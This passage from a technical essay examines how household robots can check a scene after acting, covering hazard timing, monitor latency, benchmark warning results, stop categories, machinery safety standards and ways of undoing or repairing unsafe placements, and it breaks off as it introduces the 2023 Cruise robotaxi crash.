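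The evidence for this is indirect because neither experiment had the model plan anything. GPT-5.5 tended to make the same mistake when asked repeatedly about the same images. In the test on real recordings, its verdicts followed its own distance estimates almost perfectly, so asking it to apply the rule again would not correct a bad estimate. Planning might make errors more likely if the checker also receives the planner's explanation of why everything is fine. Giving the checker only the images and the safety rules would at least remove that influence.

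Using a different model for the check should help, but its errors won't necessarily be independent of the first model's. On TouchSafeBench, all three models had difficulty recognising collisions with the surroundings. In the tabletop test, ten of eleven models from several developers tended to report no violation. If two models share this bias, their agreement that a scene is safe adds little reassurance. The human expert also had trouble with the robot's own camera views, which shows that even very different observers can fail together when the image lacks the evidence they need.

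A developer can measure the overlap by testing the checker on hazards that the robot's own planner has created. Suppose the checker catches 90% of hazards in a general test set but only half of those created by the robot's plans. In the earlier example, it would catch 2.5 of the 5 hazards instead of 4.5, and its precision would fall from about 8% to 5%. A test set made only from staged hazards would not reveal this difference.

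## How late a warning comes

A correct alarm helps only if the robot or a person can still prevent or reduce some of the harm. Once a bottle has smashed on the floor, a warning that it might fall is useless, though a warning about the broken glass could still protect someone's feet. How the harm unfolds determines how late a post-action check can come and still be useful.

### Three kinds of hazard

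For this purpose, it helps to sort hazards into three kinds:

- The harm is complete at once. A knife cuts a hand, or a glass breaks.
- The harm grows. A spill spreads across the floor, or a fire moves from a towel to a cupboard.
- The danger is not yet realised. An unstable bottle is still standing, or a knife lies within a child's reach but no child has touched it.

Let H be the total harm if nobody responds, and let h(t) be the part that nobody can prevent any more at time t. A response that takes effect at time t can prevent at most:

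H − h(t)

In the case of a cut, the harm that can no longer be prevented, h, jumps to its full value, H, when the blade touches the skin, so a later response prevents none of it. For a spill, h rises gradually, and each second of delay adds a little more. For an unstable bottle, h stays at zero until the point of no return, after which nothing can prevent the harm. A response just before that point saves the bottle as well as one a minute earlier.

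One accident can cause immediate damage, a spreading mess, and a lasting hazard. If the robot drops a glass of juice, the glass breaks at once, the juice spreads, and the shards are a danger to anyone who later walks past barefoot. A check after the drop is too late to save the glass, but it may be early enough to prevent an injury.

Farooq and colleagues argue that, for mobile robots, recognising a *potentially* unsafe situation is more useful for prevention than recognising one that is already unsafe, because the robot still has time to react.

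### The time budget

A post-action check can prevent a harm only if:

waiting + image capture + inference + physical response < time left before the point of no return

All of these times are measured from when the gripper releases the object. Inference is the time the model takes to produce a verdict. The physical response lasts from the verdict until the robot has done something that helps, such as steadying the bottle.

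Suppose the system waits five seconds for the scene to settle, the model takes 3.1 seconds and the robot needs one second to respond. A camera that takes 30 images a second adds about 0.03 seconds, so the total delay is about 9.1 seconds.

| Hazard | Time available | Result of a 9.1-second check |
|---|---|---|
| A bottle drops from a height of 0.9 metres as the gripper opens | 0.43 seconds | About 8.7 seconds too late |
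| A bottle slides at 2 mm per second towards an edge 20 mm away | 10 seconds | 0.9 seconds to spare |
| An empty pan on a lit burner overheats in five minutes | 300 seconds | Almost five minutes to spare |

The first figure is the time an object takes to fall 0.9 metres, √(2 × 0.9 / 9.81). The five minutes for the pan is an assumption, but the conclusion would be the same for two or ten minutes.

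The robot takes one second to respond, more than twice as long as the bottle takes to fall, so even an instant verdict from the model would come too late. To save the bottle, the robot would have to detect the problem before opening the gripper.

Speed matters most for the sliding bottle. The five-second wait takes up more than half of the available time. The next table shows how much time the system gains by comparing frames from the moment of release instead of waiting, assuming it detects movement after half a second.

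| Design | Time until the robot has responded | Fastest slide it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Wait five seconds, then ask the VLM | 9.1 seconds | 2.2 mm per second |
| Detect movement, then ask the VLM | 4.6 seconds | 4.3 mm per second |
| Detect movement and respond at once | 1.5 seconds | 13 mm per second |

The quickest design skips the VLM, so it would also respond to a harmless movement, such as a cloth settling. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the same trade-off for monitors that run while a robot moves. A system that spends time diagnosing a problem may respond too late to prevent a collision. One of the faster systems in the survey, RC-NF, learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the relevant objects normally move. It can signal a deviation in under 100 milliseconds, but not every deviation is dangerous.

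A harm that grows over time has no single deadline. Suppose the robot knocks over a full one-litre bottle, which loses 50 ml per second. If the robot sets it upright after 9.1 seconds, 455 ml has spilled and 545 ml is left. Without the five-second wait, the robot would set it upright after 4.1 seconds, and 795 ml would be left.

When the knife is within a child's reach, nobody knows how soon a child might touch it. If a child comes into the kitchen once an hour on average, at random moments, the chance of one arriving within 9.1 seconds is about 0.25%. Failing to notice the knife at all is a much bigger risk than noticing it a few seconds late, so a slow, accurate model is better for this kind of hazard than a fast, less accurate one.

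### Warning times in HomeSafe-Bench

*HomeSafe-Bench*, published in March 2026, has some of the most detailed measurements of when warnings arrive. It contains 438 videos of household robots, some from a physics simulator and others from a video generator. The benchmark tests monitoring during an action, so its results apply only indirectly to a check afterwards. Every test video contains a hazard, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would raise an alarm in a safe home.

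Annotators marked the course of each hazard with these moments, along with the end of the event:

1. At intent onset, the robot's action first heads towards danger.
2. The intervention deadline is 200 milliseconds before the point of no return.
3. At the point of no return, harm becomes highly probable.
4. At impact, the harm occurs.

A warning between intent onset and the deadline receives a full score. An earlier one counts as premature, and a later one receives a lower score. The table shows the percentage of videos in each group for five of the models and for HD-Guard, the benchmark's own monitoring system.

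| System | Premature | In time | After the deadline, before impact | After impact or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 19.0% | 29.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 45.0% | 12.8% | 12.6% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.7% | 7.3% | 26.5% | 55.5% |
| HD-Guard | 24.9% | 15.1% | 27.6% | 32.2% |

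InternVL3.5-8B had the highest share of timely warnings in the benchmark, at fewer than a quarter of the videos. Claude Opus 4.1 usually warned too early, while Qwen3-VL-4B usually warned late or not at all. The models seem to differ more in how readily they warn than in how well they time their warnings. Newer models may do better, though a larger model wasn't always better in this test.

Even the "in time" column is probably too favourable for the ordinary models. Each model received two seconds of video and named the moment the danger began. The score depends on the moment named, but the answer would reach a robot later than that. A model could name the right moment and still take three seconds to answer.

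The deadline is also more precise than the labels. In 235 videos that two people annotated independently, their marks for the point of no return differed by 0.8 seconds on average, four times the 200-millisecond margin. The researchers had conflicting videos annotated again to settle on one answer, but the original disagreement suggests that the boundary between "in time" and "late" is imprecise.

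### A fast model and a slow one

HD-Guard tries to get around the trade-off between speed and accuracy by using two models:

1. The fast model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, labels the current frame green, yellow or red. It looks at one frame per second while the scene is green and five per second otherwise.
2. If the label is red, the robot stops immediately.
3. If the label is yellow, a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, analyses the three latest frames in more depth. The fast model keeps watching in the meantime and can still stop the robot.

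HD-Guard's average latency was 3.10 seconds, and the inference time in the worked budget comes from this figure. Qwen3-Omni, a large model working alone, took 6.25 seconds and had a lower overall timing score, 19.4 out of 100 compared with HD-Guard's 24.9. InternVL3.5-8B scored higher than both, at 28.4, but the comparison may be unfair to HD-Guard. In the paper's case studies, HD-Guard's stopping times include the time it spent computing.

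The benchmark's figures imply that in about 19% of the videos, HD-Guard raised its first alarm only after impact. The paper reports that HD-Guard tends to react about 2.4 seconds early, and argues that this makes up for most of its latency. That may be true on average, but early reactions to some hazards don't help with the ones it reacts to late.

Latency also varies widely around the average, so a designer should plan for the slow cases. In three of the case studies, the slow model took 3.1, 4.8 and 7.1 seconds. With 7.1 seconds of inference, the total time in the worked example rises to 13.1 seconds, and the bottle sliding at 2 mm per second falls before the robot responds.

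In one case study, a robot watering a plant spilled water on a radio. The fast model raised the alarm at 2.33 seconds, just before the water reached the radio at 2.60 seconds. But the robot took another 1.56 seconds to stop, and by then the radio was wet. The slow model finished at 8.11 seconds and classified the scene as safe. If a robot needs 1.56 seconds to stop, a deadline 200 milliseconds before the point of no return is far too late. The one-second response in the worked budget may also be too short. A 1.56-second response would shrink the margin for the sliding bottle from 0.9 to about 0.3 seconds.

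Another robot drops frozen food into hot oil. The point of no return comes only 0.4 seconds after intent onset, and HD-Guard stopped the robot 0.12 seconds too late. Ice crystals had been falling from the food earlier in the video, but the slow model missed them because it receives only recent frames. Keeping earlier evidence might have gained more time here than using a faster model.

The case closest to a post-action check involves a sealed plastic container in a microwave. HD-Guard stopped the robot at 5.78 seconds, almost two seconds after the marked point of no return. According to the paper, the accident was still preventable because this sort of hazard develops slowly. A sealed container won't burst while the microwave is off, and the robot can take it out again. The marked moment was therefore not strictly a point of no return, and a warning that counts as late in the benchmark could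 still be useful in a kitchen.

### Estimating the last useful moment

A model that could tell how much time is left to prevent harm could choose between stopping immediately and looking more closely. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with their benchmark ASIMOV-2.0. Its video part has 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds, based on injury reports from US hospitals. In 94 clips, a person is realistically at risk of injury, and the other 193 show potentially confusing but harmless situations. The models had to name the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury.

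Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from the human ones by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second in 56% of the videos. An error of 0.75 seconds is longer than a fall from 0.9 metres, but hardly matters for an overheating pan. A slightly early estimate only wastes some time, but a slightly late one may lead to an injury. Jindal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to intervene earlier than GPT-5.

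These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate. But the test was in some ways easier than giving a live warning, because the question looks back at an event and Jindal and colleagues kept only the videos on which the human estimates roughly agreed. They also found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower across the benchmark, so choosing one to save inference time may reduce accuracy.

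*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test in which models see only past and current frames. It has 481 videos that lead to an accident and 259 safe ones, while HomeSafe-Bench has no safe videos. The videos show driving, homes, healthcare and industry rather than robots at work. In one, an infant starts to climb the rail of a crib and falls about eight seconds later. In another, a car ahead brakes and a cyclist is hit 1.5 seconds later.

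In the main test, a model's first warning had to name the right source of danger and come after the danger became visible but at least one second before the accident. The best of 13 models did this in 20.0% of the accident videos. Models that detected more accidents also tended to raise more false alarms on safe videos. Making a model more sensitive mostly replaced missed warnings with premature ones, without increasing the share that came at the right time.

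Zhao and colleagues left computing time out of the test and note that current models are far too slow for real-time use. In the crib example, a system with the 9.1-second budget would act about a second after the infant fell. A system that watched continuously, with 3.1 seconds for inference and one second to respond, would act almost four seconds before the fall if it recognised the danger at once.

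### The objection from irreversibility

If a warning can come this late, it seems better to ensure safety before the robot acts. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety must come before the action, and compares robots with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. A coding agent can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from a mistake, but no sandbox can contain a physical action, and a robot can't undo many of the things it does. The paper's own system, Thea, measures the free space around the robot before each movement of the base, and blocks or shortens the movement if there isn't enough.

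Dantas and colleagues point out that a system that reviews the whole plan can reject it before any irreversible effect. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call for guardrails that predict and prevent failures "rather than only detecting them after the fact". *SafeLoop* (2026) describes such a system. While the robot moves, a model predicts how likely a hazard is and how soon it will occur, and the robot returns to an earlier safe position before the harm happens.

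A picture taken after a robot has acted can't prevent harm that is complete at once, such as a cut. Review before execution, a monitor that runs during the movement, or physical limits on the robot might prevent it. A later check can only deal with what follows, for example by stopping the robot before it makes the same movement again.

Preventing a spill or a fire is better than limiting it, but a robot that fails to prevent one can still limit the damage if it notices while the harm is growing. In the example of the leaking bottle, a check that took more than nine seconds still saved over half of the water. A fire leaves less time because it can grow faster as it spreads, and eventually the robot may only be able to warn people.

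When a danger has not yet been realised, the objection is wrong about which event is irreversible. Putting a bottle near an edge is easy to undo. The irreversible event is the fall, and a check that finds the bottle still standing comes before it, so the check fits the principle that safety should come before irreversible harm. The model still has to predict that the bottle may fall, but it can base the prediction on where the bottle actually ended up.

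Thea runs a check after every attempt to handle an object. Each of its tools, such as the one for picking up an object, comes with a short description of how the world should look if the action worked, and a separate evaluator compares the result with that description. The evaluator checks for success rather than safety, but the description could include a safety condition. Thea carries out only one action at a time because, as Wang and colleagues explain, physical actions and their consequences are hard to predict.

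Checking beforehand also has limits. Dantas and colleagues note that a full review needs the complete plan, which a robot that decides step by step doesn't have. They also discuss a study of software agents that handle transactions, in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study that didn't involve robots, but it suggests that blocking unsafe actions one by one doesn't guarantee a safe result.

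A later check may also have more time to catch the hazards that require the most understanding. Sinha and colleagues distinguish physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, from semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and how people use them. They observe that semantic violations tend to have a longer gap between the mistake and the harm. One of their examples, a blanket on a space heater, would probably leave enough time even for a slow VLM. But another is giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke within seconds, so the robot has to recognise that danger before it hands over the fruit.

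## Stopping, undoing and repairing

When a check finds a blanket on a space heater, the robot can stop, reverse its last movement, lift the blanket off or make a new plan. These responses need different amounts of information and fix different problems.

| Response | What the robot needs to know | What it suits | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | That something is wrong | Harm that the robot's next movement would cause | The stove stays on and the bottle stays at the edge |
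| Reverse | How the arm has just moved | An arm that is stuck or badly placed | The arm goes back but the objects don't |
| Repair | What is wrong, where, and what a safe state would be | A stove left on, an object near an edge, a spill | A slip makes the hazard worse |
| Replan | A description of the hazard that the planner can use | Problems that take several steps to fix | The planner repeats its mistake |

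### Stopping

A stop needs so little information that even a simple motion alarm can trigger one. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, so the machine stops without control.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on.

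An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. After a post-action alarm, the arm is often already at rest, so the main decision is whether to cut its power. Many arms have brakes that hold them in place without power, but a gripper may drop the object it is holding.

In a test of *RoboSafe* on a real arm that held objects with a pump, the task was to lift a wooden cube and drop it on a person lying below. The guardrail stopped the arm after it had picked up the cube, which prevented the drop but left the arm holding the cube. If the stop had also cut power to the pump, the cube would probably have fallen. A category 2 stop keeps the power on, so the arm can hold the cube and then put it down somewhere safe.

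An arm still has power after a category 2 stop, so it can move if its controller fails. Industrial robots that stop this way therefore need a separate function that monitors the stationary arm and cuts the power if it moves.

Stopping a robot can prevent it from pushing a jar into a bottle, but can't steady a bottle that is already sliding. Stopping may also look easier in simulation than it is in reality. Liu and colleagues note that simulators often idealise safety stops, and recommend an independent emergency stop for risky tests on real robots.

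### Whether a visual check could be a safety function

Machine safety standards define a safety function as a function whose failure can immediately increase risk. For example, a light curtain stops a press when someone reaches in. Designers can rely on such a function when they argue that a machine is safe, so the standards require evidence that it rarely fails.

ISO 13849-1 grades this reliability in performance levels from a to e. At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure is between one in 10 million and one in a million per hour. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires specific levels for functions such as emergency stops, and its 2025 edition states them more explicitly than the previous one. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots such as mobile servants, sets levels according to the robot and the function.

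Current VLMs are far less reliable than this. If a robot carries out 60 actions an hour, 5 in 1,000 leave a hazard, and the check has 90% recall, it would miss about 0.03 hazards an hour, or one every 33 hours. That rate is 30,000 times the upper limit for level d. The comparison is rough, because the standards' hourly limits mainly cover hardware faults, and many missed hazards would injure nobody. The standards control software errors mostly through rules for specifying, developing and testing it. Those rules are hard to apply to a VLM, because nobody can specify every dangerous arrangement of a kitchen. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses AI in safety functions but sets no requirements.

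The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, doesn't ban learned safety functions. But if a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. It is debatable whether this covers a VLM whose weights are fixed after training. The regulation also excludes some household appliances, so the rules for a home robot depend on how the law classifies it.

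A learned visual check could therefore qualify in principle, but a manufacturer would struggle to prove that today's models are reliable enough. The check can still serve as an extra layer by requesting a stop, which a conventional safety circuit then carries out. It should not be able to cancel a stop or override a sensor that has detected a person, because a wrong "safe" result would then remove protection the robot already had.

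### Reversing the last action

To reverse an action, the robot needs a record of its own movements, but it doesn't need to understand the scene. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, describe a system of this kind for VLA policies. A small added network reads the policy's internal features and estimates the chance that the run will fail. If the estimate is too high, the system does the following:

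1. It pauses the policy.
2. It replays the arm's recent movements in reverse, either for a fixed number of steps or until the estimate falls.
3. It hands control back to the unchanged policy, which tries again.

The system records how far the arm moved, which can differ from the distance the policy commanded. If a shelf blocks the arm, a command to move 20 mm may produce a movement of only 5 mm. Reversing the full 20 mm would take the arm somewhere it hadn't been.

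Landeg and Tambe point out that moving the arm back doesn't restore the scene. A displaced glass stays displaced, and the arm may push it further on the way back. Even the arm returns only approximately to its earlier position.

The system also replays the gripper's commands in reverse, so going back past a grasp opens the fingers, and going back past a release would close them. If a badly placed bottle hasn't moved since the release, closing them might pick it up. But if the bottle has slid 10 mm, a finger could hit it and knock it over.

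There is a more general reason why running an action backwards may not undo its effects. *Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) starts from the observation that it is often much easier to disturb an arrangement than to create it. The method lets a robot disturb a finished scene at random, then uses the recording in reverse to learn a route back to the goal. But it can't simply learn from the recorded actions, because in general:

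p(s′ | s, a) ≠ p(s | s′, a)

The left side is the chance that action a changes state s into s′, and the right side is the chance that the same action changes s′ back into s. For example, a push can topple a stack of blocks, but repeating or reversing the push will not rebuild it.

Reversing an action works best when the object stays attached to something that guides its movement, such as a drawer or a door. It is much less reliable for loose objects, and it can't undo a spill.

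### Learning to reset and recover

A robot can learn to restore a scene instead of replaying movements. Early work on this aimed to help robots that learn by trial and error, which otherwise need someone to tidy up between attempts. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) jointly trained a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which tries to return everything to the starting state.

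The reset policy also acts as a reviewer. Its value function, Q_reset(s, a), estimates how well the reset would go if the robot took action a in state s. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the chance of success. The forward policy may act only if:

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

The reset policy takes over before an action happens if the action's Q-value is below a threshold, Q_min. In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78%. In a simulated pushing task, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets.

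A safety response often doesn't require a full reset. For the bottle on the shelf, a full reset would put it back on the counter, which is safe but undoes the task. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) aims for a nearby safe state instead. The system learns Q_risk(s, a), an estimate of the chance of violating a safety constraint in the future, with less weight given to later violations. It takes the task policy's action if Q_risk is at most a threshold ε, and the recovery policy's action otherwise.

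Thananjeyan and colleagues' method achieved a ratio of successes to constraint violations 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best earlier method in simulation, and 3 times better on a physical robot. But in their formulation, each attempt ends as soon as a violation occurs, so the recovery policy learns to avoid violations and gets no practice at cleaning up after them. For example, it might learn to keep a milk carton from tipping over, but not how to clean up the milk if it spills.

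Reversibility-aware reinforcement learning, introduced in 2021, estimates whether an action can be undone, but does not learn how to undo it. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes the method as training a network to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. If an agent often sees intact glasses followed by broken ones and never the opposite, the network can learn that breaking a glass is probably irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* uses a similar classifier to recognise when a robot is stuck in an irreversible state and needs a person's help.

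*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for looking only a fixed, short time ahead and applying one threshold to every situation. It replaces that method's network with an estimate that the agent updates from experience, and adds an explicit rollback step. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for learning without resets that treats reversibility as something to measure.

### Repairing the scene

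A repair changes the scene directly and does not have to follow the robot's earlier movements. To turn off a stove, for example, the robot has to know which knob controls the lit burner and which way to turn it. It then grasps the knob, turns it to "off", lets go, and looks at both the knob and the burner. If the robot chooses the wrong knob, it may light a second burner. On a gas stove, a careless turn could put out the flame while gas keeps flowing.

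To move an object away from an edge, the robot needs to find the object, a way to grasp it and a safe place to put it. A good place for a displaced glass is often where it stood before the action. The grasp is the risky part because the robot has to touch something that is already close to falling.

When something spills, the robot should first stop the source, for example by setting a leaking bottle upright. It can then put a cloth in the liquid's path and wipe up the rest. It has to know what the liquid is and what it might reach, because wiping can spread oil over a larger area and a wet cloth is unsafe near a power strip. Containing the spill may be more realistic than removing it.

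*RoboSafe* comes closest to testing a repair for safety. Its guardrail adds missing steps, such as "turn off stove", to the plan. On long simulated tasks, the average share of runs in which the agents produced a safe plan and carried it out rose from 8% to 32%. However, the guardrail relies on its log rather than on an image of the stove. It would also have no step to add for a bottle at the edge, because the robot hasn't skipped one.

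### Replanning with the verdict

When a repair takes several steps, the check can send its result to the planner as text. A message such as "The bottle is 2 cm from the front edge of the shelf. Move it back before placing the jar" is more useful than "Dangerous", which is too vague to help much. The planner can then add a grasp and a new placement for the bottle to its plan before returning to the jar.

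Text corrections work less well when a VLA policy has to carry them out itself. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue that an instruction to move the gripper to the left doesn't specify how far to move. Their model therefore returns seven numbers that specify changes to the gripper's position, rotation and opening.

To train it, Lin and colleagues disturbed successful simulated runs by shifting the arm, rotating it or making it freeze. They then looked for corrective movements and kept only those that led to success when they replayed the task, which produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections. The trained model detected failures with 91% accuracy, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. The difference was much larger for corrections. GPT-4o could detect failures fairly well, but its corrective movements had almost no similarity to the reference ones.

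Other systems give the policy different kinds of help:

- *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) gives an unchanged policy a picture of a milestone to aim for.
- *ReCoVLA* (2026) has a VLM identify the type of failure, then activates a recovery policy trained for that type. It does nothing if the VLM reports a type that was not in the training.
- *Recova* (2026) has an agent diagnose the failure, choose or develop a correction and verify that it worked. If no suitable correction exists, a person demonstrates one, which the robot can learn from.

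All of these systems are for failed tasks, and a safety version would need examples of repairs such as moving a nudged glass.

### What recovery adds in experiments

The table compares task success with and without recovery. All of the results come from simulation.

| Study and policy | Tasks | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, OpenVLA | Ten long tasks | 59.7% | 61.8% |
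| Lin and colleagues, OpenVLA | Three cube tasks | 14.7% | 37.3% |
| Lin and colleagues, π0-FAST | Three cube tasks | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Lin and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | Three cube tasks | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Landeg and Tambe, SmolVLA | Ten long tasks | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| Landeg and Tambe, π0-FAST | Ten long tasks | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| Landeg and Tambe, π0.5 | Ten long tasks | 94.7% | 96.3% |

Agentic Robot, the system by Yang and colleagues, lifts the gripper before a retry, which helps when the gripper is pressing against the table after a failed grasp. The gain is only 2.1 points, and the full system's score varied by about 1.2 points either way between repeated tests. Most of the system's advantage over plain OpenVLA therefore comes from other parts, such as splitting the task into subgoals.

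The gains in *FailSafe* look larger, but each percentage is based on only 75 runs. With recovery, OpenVLA completed 17 more runs, OpenVLA-OFT six more and π0-FAST three more. The π0-FAST difference could easily be due to chance.

Landeg and Tambe used 2,500 runs per policy for the long tasks, so their results are more reliable. They also gave the policies the same number of steps with and without recovery, so the policies with recovery had no advantage from having longer to try. Doubling the number of steps without adding recovery raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 points.

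Recovery can also make results worse. With a lower alarm threshold and longer retreats, π0.5 succeeded in 92.8% of runs, 1.9 points less than without recovery. If S and F are the shares of runs that would have succeeded and failed, c is the share of failures that recovery fixes, and b is the share of successes that it spoils, then:

change in success = cF − bS

On one set of short tasks, π0.5 already succeeded 99.2% of the time. Spoiling 1% of those successes would lower the success rate by more than fixing every failure would raise it.

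Robots also sometimes recover without a special system. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which uses a low-cost robot arm, the model π0.5 recovered from 31% of its failures and SmolVLA from 3%. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tested frontier AI agents that control robots directly. By the end of the run, the agents had recovered from 57.7% of the failed actions the paper analysed. The two papers' results aren't directly comparable because their tasks and definitions of failure differ.

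The success rates in the table do not measure whether the robot left the scene safe. A run still counts as a success if the robot completes the task but knocks over a glass while retreating.

Liu and colleagues recommend reporting a safety system's recovery success, false stops, delays and effect on ordinary tasks. For a post-action check, the most direct measure of recovery success would be the share of hazardous scenes that are safe afterward. A study should also count the new hazards that recovery creates, including when it responds to a false alarm.

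### Checking again and knowing when to give up

A robot should check again after a repair, because the repair may not have worked. Suppose 20 out of 100 repairs leave a hazard. A check with 90% recall would find 18 of those hazards. With the 56% recall that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had in the tabletop test, it would find about 11.

The new check has to cover the whole scene, since the robot may have pushed a glass to the edge while moving the bottle to safety. It should use images from before the original action as well as from before the repair. Otherwise, a glass displaced by the original action would look as if it had always been there. The settling window also has to restart when the robot releases the object.

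Repeated attempts need a limit, because after each one, a larger share of the remaining problems are ones the robot can't fix. Suppose 100 bottles stand near the edge of a shelf, and the robot's gripper fits 70 of them but is too small for the other 30. Each attempt saves 80% of the remaining bottles that fit, but knocks 10% of all the remaining bottles off the shelf.

| Attempt | Bottles saved | Bottles knocked off |
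|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

From the third attempt on, the robot breaks more bottles than it saves, so it should stop after the second and get help. The right limit depends on the hazard. A stove that is still on may justify more attempts than a bottle that isn't moving.

Existing systems use limits for similar reasons. Agentic Robot marks the task as failed and halts after a set number of unsuccessful recoveries. *Leave no Trace*, by Eysenbach and colleagues, treats a state as irreversible after N failed resets and requests a manual reset. The paper acknowledges that N failures don't prove a reset is impossible, because a better policy might succeed. Landeg and Tambe tried limits of one to five retreats with π0.5 and found no clear difference in task success. That was their only measure, and it wouldn't necessarily reflect damage done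 during a retreat, such as a broken glass.

### Rescuing the bottle at the edge

Suppose the robot has put a bottle 70 mm wide on a shelf 300 mm deep. The bottle's centre is 20 mm behind the shelf's front edge, so 15 mm of its base hangs over. The bottle is standing still, and the robot's next task is to fetch a jar.

1. **Stop.** The robot cancels the jar and holds still with its power on. Cutting the power would only delay the rescue, because the gripper is already empty.
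2. **Regrasp.** The robot takes a new image and finds the bottle's current position. It reaches in from the front with its fingers on either side of the bottle. If it reaches slightly too far, it pushes the bottle away from the edge. It then closes the gripper and uses the gripper's width to confirm that it is holding something.
3. **Place the bottle again.** Repeating "put the bottle on the shelf" might produce the same bad placement. The robot needs a specific target, such as a gap of 100 mm between the bottle and the edge. The bottle's centre then has to be 135 mm behind the edge, or 115 mm further back than before. If other objects take up that space, the robot should put the bottle somewhere else.
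4. **Check again.** After releasing the bottle, the robot watches for five seconds. The system measures the gap, looks for movement and compares the other objects on the shelf with the earlier images.

If the regrasp and the new placement take six seconds each, and the VLM takes 3.1 seconds, the whole rescue takes about 20 seconds.

A bottle sliding at 2 mm per second would fall sooner, after 10 seconds. If the system waited five seconds and then asked the VLM, only 1.9 seconds would remain, too little for a six-second grasp. If it detected the movement in the first half second and then asked the VLM, 6.4 seconds would remain, just enough for the grasp. If less time remained, the robot could hold its open hand in front of the bottle to block the slide, then regrasp it.

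If the second check shows that the bottle is still too close to the edge, the robot can take a new image and try once more. If that also fails, it should leave the bottle alone, keep the jar off the shelf and call a person.

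## Choosing a response that does not add harm

The system has to weigh the harm a response could prevent against the harm it could cause. Reaching for a bottle near an edge is worth the risk if the bottle may really fall, but if the check was wrong and the bottle is stable, reaching can only make things worse.

### Comparing the expected harm

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real and H the harm it does if nobody acts. For each possible response, let q be the chance that it works in time and c the average harm that the response itself causes. Then:

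expected harm = p(1 − q)H + c

If the robot continues, q and c are both zero and the expected harm is pH. A response is better than continuing if pqH is greater than c.

Suppose the robot puts down a jug and the VLM reports water beside an extension socket on the worktop, but the shiny patch might be a reflection. The table sets H at 100 and compares p values of 8% and 60%. The 8% is the precision of the example check with 5 hazards in 1,000 actions. The values of q and c are invented for illustration.

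| Response | q | c | Expected harm if p = 8% | Expected harm if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0% | 0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |
| Stop and do nothing else | 10% | 0.2 | 7.4 | 54.2 |
| Call a person and wait | 50% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 30.5 |
| Wipe at once | 80% | 8 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| Look again, wipe if confirmed | – | – | 3.5 | 24.0 |
| Switch the socket off remotely | 95% | 1 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

When p is 8%, wiping at once is worse than doing nothing, because most of these alarms are false and each wipe risks knocking something over or pushing real water into the socket. When p is 60%, wiping at once prevents far more harm than it causes.

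The row for looking again needs a longer formula:

p(1 − rq′)H + (pr + (1 − p)f)c

Here r is the share of real spills that the second look confirms, f is the share of false alarms that it repeats, and q′ is the chance that wiping still works after the delay. The table uses r = 90%, f = 5% and q′ = 75%. With these values, looking first is better than wiping at once when p is below about 39%. Above that, the delay and the extra missed spills outweigh the benefit of fewer wipes.

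The second look has to provide new evidence. If it repeats 90% of the false alarms, perhaps because it uses the same camera angle, the expected harm at p = 8% rises from 3.5 to 9.8, which is worse than either wiping at once or doing nothing.

Switching the socket off is the best response in both columns because it does little harm when the alarm is false. The robot can do it on weak evidence and then take its second look without hurrying. This depends on what is plugged in, since cutting power to a freezer or a medical device would do more harm than cutting power to a toaster.

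The value of p should come from testing the check on the robot's own work. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* warns that VLMs' uncertainty estimates are poorly calibrated, so a model that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often.

A single value for c can also be misleading, because some responses are almost harmless if the system has interpreted the scene correctly but very harmful if it hasn't, as a robotaxi crash in San Francisco showed.

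### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a driverless taxi service in the city. It hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of Exponent's report with a California regulator, along with a law firm's investigation of how the company behaved after the crash.

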